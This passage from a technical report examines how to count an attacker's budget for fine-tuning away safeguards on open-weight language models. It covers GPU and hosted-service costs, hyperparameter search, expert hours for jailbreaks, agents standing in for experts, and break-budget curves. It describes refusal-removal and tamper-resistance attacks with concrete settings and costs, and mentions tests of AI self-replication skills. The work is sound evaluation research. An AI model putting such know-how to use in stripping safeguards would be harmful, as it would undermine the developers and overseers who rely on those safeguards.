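Including the purchase price gives a very different answer, which depends on how much else the owner does with the chip. Suppose an H200 and its share of a server cost $40,000 and last four years. If the chip is always busy, the purchase price comes to about $1.14 per hour, or $39 for the attack. If it is busy only a tenth of the time, the attack's share is about $390, more than twice the on-demand rental price. All these figures are defensible, so anyone giving a dollar figure for owned hardware has to state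 whether it includes the purchase price and how busy they assume the chip is.

Hosted services run the fine-tuning on their own chips, and many charge by the token. Together AI charges for all tokens processed in training and validation, at a rate that depends on model size, training method and whether the customer uses LoRA. If the customer turns off packing, it charges for the number of examples times the maximum sequence length, so short examples cost as much as full-length ones. Renting a server to use the finished model costs extra.

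Tinker, the fine-tuning service of Thinking Machines Lab, charged $0.44 per million tokens from 17 July 2026 to train Qwen3-8B, a model slightly larger than those O'Brien and colleagues attacked. At that rate, 305 million tokens would cost $134, less than the $184 for rented H200s. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026), however, estimates that the service costs roughly two to four times as much as raw GPU time for small models that customers could run themselves. The two comparisons differ because the attack used its GPUs inefficiently. If it had matched the 41% utilization achieved in pretraining, it would have taken only about 8.7 GPU-hours and cost $47, and Tinker would have been almost three times as expensive. Hosted fine-tuning providers bear the cost of idle chips, so a customer with inefficient software can save money by using a hosted service.

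Reinforcement learning costs more on such a service because the customer also pays for the text the model generates. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists generation with its Inkling 2 Small model at $1.00 per million tokens. If an attacker generated ten tokens for every token trained on, generation would add $10 per million training tokens to the training charge.

Other services charge for time. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the reinforcement fine tuning API* prices training for o4-mini, a closed model, at $100 per hour. A 17-hour run would cost $1,700, regardless of how many chips OpenAI used or tokens those chips processed.

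Hosted services also bill for failures differently. Together AI refunds jobs that fail because of an error and charges for completed steps when a customer cancels, while OpenAI charges only for work that updates the model. An attacker who rents a chip pays for every hour, including those before a crash.

However, a hosted price is relevant to a durability claim only if the attacker could use the service. The provider has to offer the model, and it can inspect the training data and refuse the job. An attacker training on obviously hazardous text would have good reason to rent or own chips instead.

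### Dollar figures in the literature

Two papers from 2023 reported low costs for removing a model's refusals. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish) reported a budget of less than $200 and one GPU for models with up to 70 billion parameters. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues) reported less than $0.20 for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples through OpenAI's service.

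The first figure is a budget for running the training on a GPU, while the second is a token bill from a company that supplied the chips and software, so the thousandfold difference between them doesn't mean that one model was a thousand times as durable as the other. OpenAI charged $8 per million training tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo at the time, so $0.20 paid for at most 25,000 tokens. The same number of tokens would cost about one cent at Tinker's 2026 rate for Qwen3-8B, while Together AI would charge $4, its minimum per job for most models. For attacks this small, the provider's billing rules can affect the price more than the amount of training does.

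With short examples, thousands of steps can cost less than the tens of dollars that Casper and colleagues mentioned in 2026. Three thousand steps with 16 examples of 200 tokens each process 9.6 million tokens, about 3% of the number processed in the attack on the filtered models. At that attack's speed per token, the run would take about half an hour on two H200s and cost about $6 at Nebius' on-demand rate. Steps this short might use the chips less efficiently, but at a third of the speed the run would still cost less than $20.

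These figures are the prices of particular runs, and a defender also has to decide how much an attacker might be willing to spend. One argument is that budgets should be far higher than those in most papers. If the concern is that the open-source community will remove refusals from popular models, the budget could be $1 million or more. For a state or a large terrorist group, it could be 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch. The first figure is far above the $6 that the job can cost, but only one person or group has to pay it, and they can then publish the altered weights for everyone else.

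Whether $1 million is a sensible budget depends on the model. At Nebius' on-demand H100 rate, pretraining one of the models that O'Brien and colleagues attacked would cost about $70,000. (Their $476,000 compute contract covered all the project's pretraining runs.) An attacker with $1 million could train such a model from scratch fourteen times, so a claim that its safeguard withstands a $1 million attack would be pointless.

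The 2.1 million H100-hours that OpenAI reports for gpt-oss-120b would cost about $9.5 million at the same rate, so 1% to 10% is roughly $95,000 to $950,000. That would pay for about 500 to 5,000 runs of 34 H200-hours each. An attacker could spend the money on one very long run or on trying many different settings, and a test that reports the cost of a single run doesn't cover the second possibility.

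## Counting the runs that failed: the cost of hyperparameter search

An attacker usually doesn't know in advance which hyperparameters will break a safeguard. These are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and the number of steps, and the experiments on RepNoise and TAR showed that they can determine whether an attack works. Each trial, meaning one complete attack run with one choice of hyperparameters, uses part of the attacker's budget, so a paper that reports only the successful run can understate the budget needed to find it.

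### The expected cost of a first success

Suppose each trial costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of how the other trials went. Then:

expected spending to first success = *c*/*p*

chance of success within *n* trials = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one trial in ten succeeds, the attacker needs ten trials on average. At $184 per trial, the on-demand price of the 34-GPU-hour attack on the filtered models, ten trials cost $1,840. Just over half of such attackers would succeed within seven trials, but an attacker who wants a 95% chance of success has to budget for 29, or $5,336.

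An evaluator has to estimate *p* from a limited number of trials. If four out of 40 random trials succeed, the best estimate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 23%, so the expected number of trials could be from about four to 25.

If all 40 trials fail, the chance of success per trial, *p*, could still be as high as 7.2%, because even at that rate there is a 5% chance of 40 failures in a row. At that rate, an attacker needs 14 trials on average, about a third of what the evaluator ran. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) use similar reasoning for closed models. They estimate the cost of finding a jailbreak (a prompting technique that gets a model to answer harmful requests) that works on at least 75% of requests in a domain. Where none of their candidates worked that reliably, they report a lower bound of $14,200.

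The value of *p* also depends on the range the attacker searches. Suppose a safeguard fails only at learning rates between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴. An attacker who picks rates at random between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, with equal chances for each factor of ten, lands in that window a third of the time. An attacker who knows to raise the lower limit to 10⁻⁵ lands in it half the time.

Real trials aren't fully independent either. Those with similar settings tend to succeed or fail together, so 29 trials at nearly the same learning rate are much less informative than 29 spread over a wide range. Timm and colleagues correct for this by measuring how many techniques their jailbreaks share and raising the estimated cost if the successful ones are near-duplicates. A similar correction for fine-tuning would need a measure of how alike two sets of hyperparameters are.

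### Plotting the best result against the number of trials

Machine-learning researchers faced the same problem when comparing ordinary models, because a model can look better simply because its developers tuned it more. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the best score a researcher should expect after *n* random trials, for every *n* up to the number actually run. If P(V ≤ *v*) is the share of trials that scored *v* or less, then:

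expected best score after *n* trials = Σ *v* × [P(V ≤ *v*)ⁿ − P(V < *v*)ⁿ]

The sum covers every score *v* that occurred, and the bracket is the probability that *v* is the highest of *n* scores. The calculation uses only the search's existing results, so it requires no further training.

The same method works for attacks. Suppose an evaluator runs 40 random trials, of which four reach a harmfulness score of 0.8 and 36 stay at 0.1:

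| Trials | Chance of at least one success | Expected best score | Cost at $184 per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.17 | $184 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.39 | $920 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.56 | $1,840 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.71 | $3,680 |
| 29 | 95% | 0.77 | $5,336 |
| 40 | 99% | 0.79 | $7,360 |

A paper that reported only the best result would give this safeguard a score of 0.8, the same as a safeguard that failed in all 40 trials, even though an attacker would find the second much easier to break.

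Dodge and colleagues showed that model rankings can reverse as the number of trials grows. In one text-classification task, logistic regression did better than a neural network for up to about ten trials, and the neural network did better after that. They also estimated that matching the published score of a well-known question-answering model would take 55 random trials, or 18 GPU-days. The original paper hadn't reported how its authors found their settings, which was common at the time. Of 50 papers that Dodge and colleagues sampled from a 2018 conference, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

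They also give a rule for comparing searches of different sizes that also applies to safeguards. If one safeguard survives 40 trials and another fails within five, the first looks more durable, assuming the trials were equally strong. If the first survives only five trials and the second fails on the fortieth, the comparison doesn't show which is more durable, because the first might also have failed within 40 trials.

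Later work has focused on how uncertain these curves are. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) compared two text classifiers using different samples of 25 trials from the same search, and the samples led to contradictory conclusions about whether one classifier ever overtook the other. Bootstrap resampling, a standard way of estimating uncertainty, doesn't solve the problem, a finding that Lourie and colleagues credit to *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020). They developed confidence bands that contain the entire true curve with a chosen probability. When the average cost per trial differs between models, they recommend multiplying the number of trials by that cost.

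The curve that Dodge and colleagues propose stops at the number of trials actually run. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) presents a formula for extrapolating beyond that point and tests it on language-model pretraining, fine-tuning and image classification. The formula could help an evaluator who can run only 40 trials estimate what an attacker would find with 400. But it relies on scores changing in a simple way near the best settings, which may not happen in attacks on safeguards. RepNoise, for example, had no clean cutoff between learning rates that left the model fluent and those that wrecked it.

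### Forty trials for each model and attack

Most papers on tamper resistance report a few fixed attacks. For TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues instead searched for the best settings for each combination of model and attack. For eight of their nine attacks, they ran 40 trials per attack on each of the 21 models, or 6,720 trials in total.

Each trial used a learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, one of six step limits from 16 to 1,024, and a constant or cosine schedule. The search also covered three formats for the training conversations and, for LoRA, the size of the added matrices. Optuna, a hyperparameter search program, used earlier results to choose each trial's settings to maximize harmfulness. The researchers then discarded every trial that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%, and kept the most harmful of the rest.

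The batch size was 16 per device. Hossain and colleagues don't state the number of devices, so the totals below assume one:

| | Steps | Example passes |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest trial | 16 | 256 |
| Longest trial | 1,024 | 16,384 |
| 40 trials, with each step limit equally common | about 13,300 | about 213,000 |
| 40 trials of maximum length | 40,960 | 655,360 |

One sweep (all the trials for one model and attack) can therefore use up to 40 times as many example passes as its longest trial, and about four times as many as the longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues. The true total may be much lower, because the settings also specify one epoch over 1,350 examples, which takes only 85 steps at this batch size. In common training software, a step limit overrides an epoch limit, so a 1,024-step trial would go through the data about 12 times. If the epoch limit applied instead, a sweep would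 use at most 54,000 example passes.

Even the upper bound of 655,360 example passes would cost only about $80 in training, assuming that examples average 200 tokens (about 131 million tokens in total), the model is similar in size to the filtered models, and the cost per token is the same as in the attack on them. The attacker also has to test the result of each trial, which can take longer than a short training run. The shortest trial trains on 256 examples, fewer than the 560 questions that Hossain and colleagues used to measure general ability.

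Every model's highest harmfulness score across the nine attacks was above 0.74, and for undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters it was 0.86 to 0.90. Released weights protected by TAR did somewhat better, with a highest score 0.12 below the undefended model's, but TAR had already reduced the MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 in smaller sweeps of 30 trials with 64 examples, so the larger model was no safer.

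An attacker probably wouldn't have to try all nine attacks. One kind of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt, was the most harmful for 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 with full-parameter training and 0.81 with LoRA. In a separate test of 70 trials, letting the search use two more optimizers didn't produce a stronger attack, but increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 did.

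Hossain and colleagues did no hyperparameter search for the remaining attack, which changes the model's internal representations of the prompt instead of its weights. Each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run, so they used one configuration from an earlier paper. The attack increased harmfulness relatively little in models with seven or eight billion parameters, but this compares one untuned configuration with the best of 40 fine-tuning trials. A fairer comparison would have given this attack the same compute as those 40 trials, which was enough for five or six runs.

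TamperBench also reports each model's average score over the malicious attacks, partly to indicate how much searching an attacker might need. The average is a poor measure of this because it uses the best result from each sweep, so it would be the same whether 1 or 30 of a sweep's 40 trials succeeded. The share of trials that succeeded would be more informative, although the formulas above would apply only roughly because Optuna's trials aren't independent. An evaluator could avoid this problem by running a separate batch of random trials.

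### Tuning a defence against a weaker attack

Hossain and colleagues also tested whether defences work better when their own hyperparameters are tuned, using a simplified version of TAR and Booster, a defence that tries to reduce how much the model learns from a harmful training step. They first created a weakened LoRA attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful training data. They searched for its strongest settings on each undefended model, then for the defence settings that best withstood that attack. Finally, they ran new searches with both the weakened and the full-strength attack on the defended models.

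The last step makes the test much more convincing. If the researchers had reported just how the defence did against the attack used to tune it, they would have shown only that it could resist one set of hyperparameters, and an attacker could choose others.

Against the weakened attack, tuning lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 for Booster on Qwen3-8B, from 0.56 to 0.41 for Booster on Llama-3-8B, and from 0.39 to 0.22 for the TAR variant on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, every combination of defence and model scored at least 0.82, with or without tuning.

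An evaluator who tested only the weakened attack on Qwen3-8B would have ranked tuned Booster far ahead, but testing only the full-strength attack would have shown little difference. Both results are correct for their budgets. The first could matter for a customer who accidentally includes some harmful examples in a mostly harmless dataset, but it is very weak evidence of how the safeguard would hold up against someone who sets out to remove it.

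Step counts also greatly understate the difference between the two attacks. The longest full-strength trial has 16 times as many steps as the longest weakened one, but 800 times as many passes over harmful examples. At 16 examples per step, 64 steps with 2% harmful data include about 20 such passes, while the full-strength attack includes up to 16,384. The ratio would be about 66 if the full-strength attack stopped after one epoch.

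The researchers tuned both defences against the weak attack, so these results don't show that tuning a defence is useless against strong attacks. Tuning them against the full-strength attack might have found better settings, but it would have taken more compute and might have done more damage to the model's general ability.

### Which trials to charge to the attacker

The total budget of a sweep measures the evaluator's effort and shouldn't count as the attacker's budget. A real attacker can stop after the first success, while an evaluator looking for the worst case usually runs every trial. If one trial in ten succeeds, an attacker needs ten trials on average, so a 40-trial sweep overstates the attacker's expected budget by a factor of four. If half succeed, it overstates that budget by a factor of 20.

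An attacker who has tuned an attack on an undefended model can try the same settings first on the defended one. If they work, the search on the defended model takes only one trial. The earlier trials also used resources, but the attacker may have run them for another purpose or copied the settings from someone else. A defence evaluation should therefore include a trial with the best settings for the undefended model. If that trial fails and a new search succeeds, the difference in budget between the two is a reasonable estimate of how much searching the defence adds.

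Once someone publishes working settings for a particular set of weights, later attackers can skip the search. TamperBench makes this easy by letting users rerun attacks from saved configurations, which also helps researchers replicate results. The search budget therefore matters mainly for the first attacker, and only until that person shares the settings or the altered weights.

Stopping bad trials early also reduces the cost of searching. Suppose an attacker can recognize every failure after spending *s* on it, and completes only the successful trial. The expected cost becomes:

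*c* + *s* × (1 − *p*)/*p*

With *c* = $184, *p* = 0.1 and *s* = *c*/10, this gives about $350 instead of $1,840. Real screening makes mistakes, but the savings can still be large. Timm and colleagues estimate that trying each jailbreak on eight requests, then testing only the promising ones on about 100, lowers the median cost from $925 to $164 for Grok 4.5 and from about $3,300 to $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Early results may be less reliable in fine-tuning. Some of the original attacks on TAR succeeded despite a sharp early jump in the loss, so an attacker who stopped every run with a bad start would have missed them.

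Early stopping also requires a way to tell which trials are working. TamperBench measures harmfulness with an automated scorer after every trial. An attacker who wants to remove refusals can use a public scorer or read a few answers, so having a scorer gives the evaluator little advantage.

It's a bigger advantage when the attacker is trying to teach the model something it never learned. The WMDP questions are public, but even false biology documents can raise scores on them, so a search guided by those scores could choose a useless model. An attacker without the relevant expertise might not notice.

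Some evaluators deliberately give the attacker too much information. In their 2022 experiments, Henderson and colleagues ran 50 trials per search over the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of layers to train. They limited the attacker's training data but used the entire evaluation set to choose the best trial, which they acknowledge strongly favours the attacker. This makes sense for a worst-case test, but an attacker who has to choose with less data may need more than 50 trials.

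The following rules avoid most double counting:

| Expense | First attacker | Later attacker with published settings |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on undefended models | Only if no suitable settings are available | No |
| Failed trials on the defended model | Yes, until the first success | No |
| Trials stopped early | Only the part that ran | No |
| Successful run | Yes | Yes, unless the altered weights are available |
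| Testing the results | After every trial | Once |
| Trials after the first success | No | No |

A serious argument for leaving search out of the budget altogether is that a defender can't recall open weights, so a safeguard has to withstand the best-prepared attacker, who may already know the right settings. On this view, counting 39 failed trials makes a weak safeguard look hard to break. A developer could also inflate the budget by searching an unnecessarily wide range of learning rates, which lowers *p* without changing the model.

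An evaluator's count of failed runs can also be too low for a less prepared attacker, who would waste more runs without the evaluator's working software, spare chips and experience with similar attacks. Timm and colleagues warn that their dollar estimates assume an attacker with access to their tools. Casper and colleagues point out that testing every possible attack would take too much compute, and that nobody yet knows which configurations a good test can safely leave out. A sweep can therefore miss settings that thousands of people working on a popular model would eventually find.

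The case for counting little of the search in an attacker's budget is stronger for refusal-based safeguards, because the attacks are well known, success is easy to check and working settings spread quickly. For most attackers, the successful run alone is then the better estimate of the budget, and the expected total up to the first success applies mainly to whoever breaks the model first. For models trained on filtered data, the search may be a larger and more lasting part of the budget, since an attacker has to find suitable text as well as hyperparameters and can't easily tell whether a trial has worked.

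## Adding expertise and working time to the budget

Renting chips for the longest attack on the filtered models costs about $184, assuming the attacker can get the run to work. That requires choosing training software, formatting the data, fitting the model into the chips' memory, fixing crashes, and checking that the result is useful. An experienced machine-learning engineer might manage this in an afternoon, while someone who has never trained a model might need weeks or give up.

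Compute units leave out expertise and working time because they measure only what the chips do. A run's FLOPs are the same whether the attacker spent five hours or 200 hours preparing it. An attacker who never gets the software to start uses almost no compute, so a compute budget doesn't show the failure.

Attackers need skill mainly to set up an attack rather than to run each step. A defence that multiplies the steps needed by ten adds chip time but probably very little human work, unless the attacker also needs more data or more trials.

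### How Common Criteria scores an attacker

IT security has an established way to combine expertise and time into one number. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards and operating systems. Its evaluators measure attacker effort, called attack potential, by scoring five factors and adding the points. The values below come from the standard's evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022).

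| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks and 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack can't be carried out |
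| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. A proficient person is familiar with how this type of product behaves, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies only when an attack needs expert skill in clearly different fields.

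Knowledge of the target means information about the product under attack, from public documents to secrets that only a few people know. The window of opportunity reflects how long the attacker needs access, how many copies of the product the attack uses up, and the risk of detection. Equipment is standard if anyone can readily get it, specialised if getting it takes some effort or money, and bespoke if someone has to build it specially or it is very expensive.

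A total of 0 to 9 points is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. A product is judged by the easiest attack that succeeds, so if its developer claims it resists attackers with High potential, it fails if a single attack worth 21 points works.

### Rating a fine-tuning attack

Suppose an attacker wants to teach a model knowledge that its developer filtered out of the pretraining data. The work takes six weeks, mostly spent collecting and checking text, and needs a machine-learning expert and an expert in the subject. The attacker rents the chips. The table compares this attack with removing refusals using published settings. Both sets of scores are illustrative.

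| Factor | Teaching withheld knowledge | Removing refusals with published settings |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 | 0 |
| Expertise | 8 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 (Moderate) | 3 (Basic) |

The equipment score is debatable. In the smartcard version of the method, standard equipment costs less than €10,000 and bespoke equipment more than €200,000 (O'Donoghue, 2026, *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*). A $184 rental is well under the €10,000 limit, but a $40,000 chip is over it. Scoring the chips as specialised would add four points to each total without changing either rating.

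Two of the five factors usually score zero once the weights are public. The attacker can make unlimited copies, work on them for as long as necessary and destroy any number of them without the developer noticing. The window of opportunity therefore scores zero, unless the attacker uses a hosted fine-tuning service that inspects the data. Knowledge of the target also scores zero if the weights and published documents are enough for the attack. It could score more if the attack depends on details of the defence the developer has kept secret, although those details may leak or turn out to be unnecessary.

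In the Common Criteria's attack-potential ratings, knowledge of the target and window of opportunity account for 21 of the 57 available points. An attack on open weights scores no points for either, so its rating depends only on time, expertise and equipment. An attack by multiple experts with standard equipment would have to take more than three months to be rated High.

An older criticism of the method also applies here. *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) raises the concern that evaluation laboratories have limited resources, while real attackers may have unlimited resources and expert skill. The slides conclude that laboratories struggle to keep up when attackers have free access to a product and know how it works. Attackers normally have both this access and this knowledge when a model's weights are open.

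### What the total hides

Adding the points treats different factors, such as expertise and time, as interchangeable. Between one month and four, each additional month adds three points, the same as the difference between a layman and a proficient person. The table therefore equates basic competence with about one month of elapsed time. Common Criteria acknowledges that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies, and nobody has calibrated them for fine-tuning.

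Attacks with the same total can also be feasible for very different people. An attack scores ten points if it takes a proficient person two months with standard equipment, or if it takes an expert a day with specialised equipment. A patient hobbyist could carry out the first attack but not the second, so a defender who wants to know which attackers to worry about needs the separate scores.

There is a possible justification for adding. Suppose *N* people might want to attack a model, and shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ of them have the necessary skill, time and equipment. If these are independent, the number who can attack is:

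*N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so points would add up correctly if each score were proportional to −log *p*. But the Common Criteria points don't come from such estimates, and the factors aren't independent. According to the manual, expertise or equipment can substitute for time. Someone with the skill to fine-tune a model is also more likely to have access to chips.

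The method also handles multi-part attacks poorly. O'Donoghue, who chairs a group of attack experts at the industry body GlobalPlatform, describes an attack on a phone's secure processor that chained four vulnerabilities. Each scored only six to eight points for the work of finding it, and the smartcard version of the method gives no rating to scores below 16 points. Adding all four would give 24 to 32 points, but would count the same expert four times. An attack that combines fine-tuning with documents in the prompt raises a similar problem.

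The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores identification (working out an attack) separately from exploitation (repeating it), because a published script can make exploitation much easier, and then adds the two scores. But for open weights, that total would describe only the first attacker. If the first attacker publishes the altered weights, a layman can download them within a day, and that download scores zero on every factor.

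### Expert hours against hosted models

The clearest measurements of human effort come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, in two leading systems released six months apart. The jailbreak had to achieve a high rate of compliance with requests about biological misuse. Finding one took ten minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

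The two times cover different kinds of work, because the expert found and applied an already public vulnerability on the first system but had to develop a new jailbreak on the second. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar jailbreak, but gives no measured time for novices. The test also measured whether the system complied, which doesn't show that its answers were accurate or that a novice could use them.

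Effort varies just as much between types of request to the same system. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) gives about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Anyone reporting "expert-hours" therefore has to name the type of request as well as the model. Davies also reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

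The hours an expert needs to jailbreak a hosted system don't transfer directly to open weights. On a well-defended hosted system, much of that time can go into getting past models that monitor the conversation. Someone who runs an open-weight model can switch those off and use methods, such as fine-tuning, that a hosted system may not allow. Prompting and training are also different skills, so a person who takes seven hours to find a jailbreak might be faster or slower at setting up a training run.

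The developer of a hosted system can fix a weakness after someone finds it, which forces the next attacker to start again. With open weights, the first attacker can share the altered model. If 1,000 people use it, the first attacker's seven hours of work come to about 25 seconds per user.

Expert hours also have to exclude time when nobody is working. The 17-hour attack on the filtered models might need an hour of attention after it starts, or none, so calling it "17 hours of effort" would confuse computing time with the attacker's working time.

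### The resources behind OpenAI's gpt-oss study

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

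Wallace and colleagues describe their attacker mostly by ability. The attacker has technical expertise, machine-learning knowledge, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialised data and a high compute budget ("e.g., 7 figures USD in GPU hours"). They assume that the attacker lacks the expertise and compute to train a comparable model from scratch.

That seven-figure budget is what the attacker is assumed to have, and OpenAI may have spent a different amount. Seven figures could mean anything from $1 million to almost $10 million. Pretraining gpt-oss-120b would cost about $9.5 million at the on-demand price used earlier, so an attacker near the top of that range could afford the chips to train a replacement, and the obstacle would be expertise.

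The real team had resources that few outsiders could match. The paper has five authors and thanks four other people for help with training. The team used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software, which the company calls its "field-leading training stack". For biology, they combined public datasets with internal ones, including one made with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and generated more data with OpenAI's o3 model. For cybersecurity, they trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles with a hidden answer.

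Wallace and colleagues note that some of the biology datasets probably took more expertise to build than a novice would have. They also acknowledge that their data is limited in size and diversity, because collecting it requires careful work by specialists. By contrast, one extra stage of reinforcement learning with only "mild hyperparameter tuning" brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0%. Expertise seems to have mattered much more for adding capability than for removing refusals.

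The extra training improved many of the biology scores, partly because the model stopped refusing. In cybersecurity, the gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues attribute this partly to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble using tools, which training on security puzzles didn't fix. A larger budget of the same kind might therefore have achieved little more.

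The study is hard to place on any of the scales discussed so far because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, it omits basic figures such as the batch size and step count. One graph shows biology scores rising during training, but its caption describes the horizontal axis only as linear in steps. The description of the attacker also omits working hours. The study is good evidence of what a skilled and well-funded team could achieve with gpt-oss in 2025, but it doesn't show how much less skill or funding would have been enough.

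### Agents in place of experts

AI agents can now do much of the software work that fine-tuning requires, such as writing scripts, fixing errors, starting trials and comparing results. This moves part of the attacker's cost from expert hours to API charges (what the attacker pays to use the agent) and compute. The total becomes:

cost = human hours × hourly wage + API charges + GPU rental

In an invented example, an expert spends ten hours on an attack at $100 per hour and rents $184 of GPU time. The total is $1,184, of which compute is 16%. A non-expert using an agent spends one hour at $25, pays $100 in API charges and uses twice as much GPU time ($368) because the agent makes more failed attempts. The total falls to $493, of which compute and API charges make up 95%. An attack can therefore become cheaper and need less skill while its compute budget doubles, though the balance will depend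 on the agent and the task.

An agent could also take over the work of renting the chips. AISI's RepliBench tests skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, including buying compute from a cloud provider and passing identity checks for financial services. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified versions of the real ones.

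Subject expertise may be getting easier to replace too. By late 2025, every frontier model that AISI tested was better than human experts at troubleshooting questions about biology and chemistry experiments. But hosted models have their own safeguards and may refuse to prepare hazardous training data. An attacker could use an open-weight agent instead and pay for more GPU time. However, an attacker who already has a model that can write the missing documents accurately may have little reason to train another model on them.

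Security evaluators have started to consider how AI agents affect their ratings. O'Donoghue's slides list agentic AI as a "new topic" under the time needed to find a vulnerability and build an exploit. For fine-tuning, agents affect the expertise score at least as much as the time score. A claim that an attack "requires an expert" now needs a date and the name of the best agent the evaluators tried, much as a price in dollars needs a date.

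### Three ways to state skill

A durability claim could include skill as a separate field, as hours at each skill level, or as wages added to the dollar total. Suppose the attack that teaches a model withheld knowledge takes 40 hours of a machine-learning expert's time, 160 hours of a subject expert's time and 34 H200-hours. At an assumed wage of $100 per hour, the three versions would be:

| Method | Statement of the budget |
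|---|---|
| Separate field | 34 H200-hours; requires experts in machine learning and the subject |
| Hours by skill level | 34 H200-hours; 40 machine-learning expert hours; 160 subject expert hours |
| Wages | $20,184 |

A separate field is the easiest to fill in, because the evaluators only have to describe who did the work. It also avoids adding unlike quantities. A November 2026 proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, makes a similar separation and would grade jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). But a label such as "expert" is vague, and it doesn't show whether the work took an afternoon or a year.

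Hours by skill level are more informative but harder to measure, because evaluators need people at each level who don't already know the answer. Some of those people will fail, so evaluators should report the time limit and the share who succeeded within it. If three of ten novices succeed in an average of 20 hours and the other seven give up after 40, reporting only "20 novice hours" would be misleading. Evaluators could also test novices with and without an agent, and record the API charges separately.

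Including wages gives a single total and shows how little of the cost may be compute. In this example, the chips account for less than 1%. But having $20,184 doesn't guarantee that someone could carry out the attack, because a subject expert may refuse to work for a criminal group at any wage. The attack could also cost less than the total, since a volunteer may charge nothing. The total also varies by country and year, even for the same work.

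Hours by skill level are the best of the three when someone has measured them, because readers can apply their own wages but can't recover the hours from a dollar total. Most evaluators don't have enough people to run such a test, but with almost no extra effort they could describe who carried out the attack, how long they worked and what help they had from agents.

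## Reporting resistance as a curve over budget

When a safeguard withstands 1,000 steps, that figure is a lower bound only for the attacks tested, and even a small change can make an attack much faster. In their work on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues tried to restore hazardous biology knowledge to protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and counted the steps until accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions passed 60%. The model protected by RMU was still below 60% after 510 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but passed it in 40 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶.

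A result at one stopping point also doesn't show whether a defence prevents an attack or only delays it. For example, the main results in *Gradient Immunity* (2026) give one attack success rate before harmful fine-tuning and one after. For the paper's own defence, the two rates are equal in all six combinations of model and dataset. A defence that blocks the attack permanently would produce this result, but so would one that fails a hundred steps after the stopping point. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs a curve that plots harmfulness and capability against the budget used so far.

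### Break budgets and their ratio

A cost curve gives a single number once the evaluator has decided what counts as a break. Let *H*(*b*) be the model's harmfulness after an attack has spent budget *b*, and *C*(*b*) its score on a test of general capability. The evaluator sets a harm threshold φ and a capability floor κ. The break budget is then:

*B*(φ, κ) = the smallest tested *b* for which *H*(*b*) ≥ φ and *C*(*b*) ≥ κ

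Each attack has its own break budget, and an attacker would choose the attack with the lowest one. The break budget of a successful attack is an upper bound on the budget needed to break the safeguard, since a better attack might need less.

Dividing by the result for the undefended model shows how much the defence adds:

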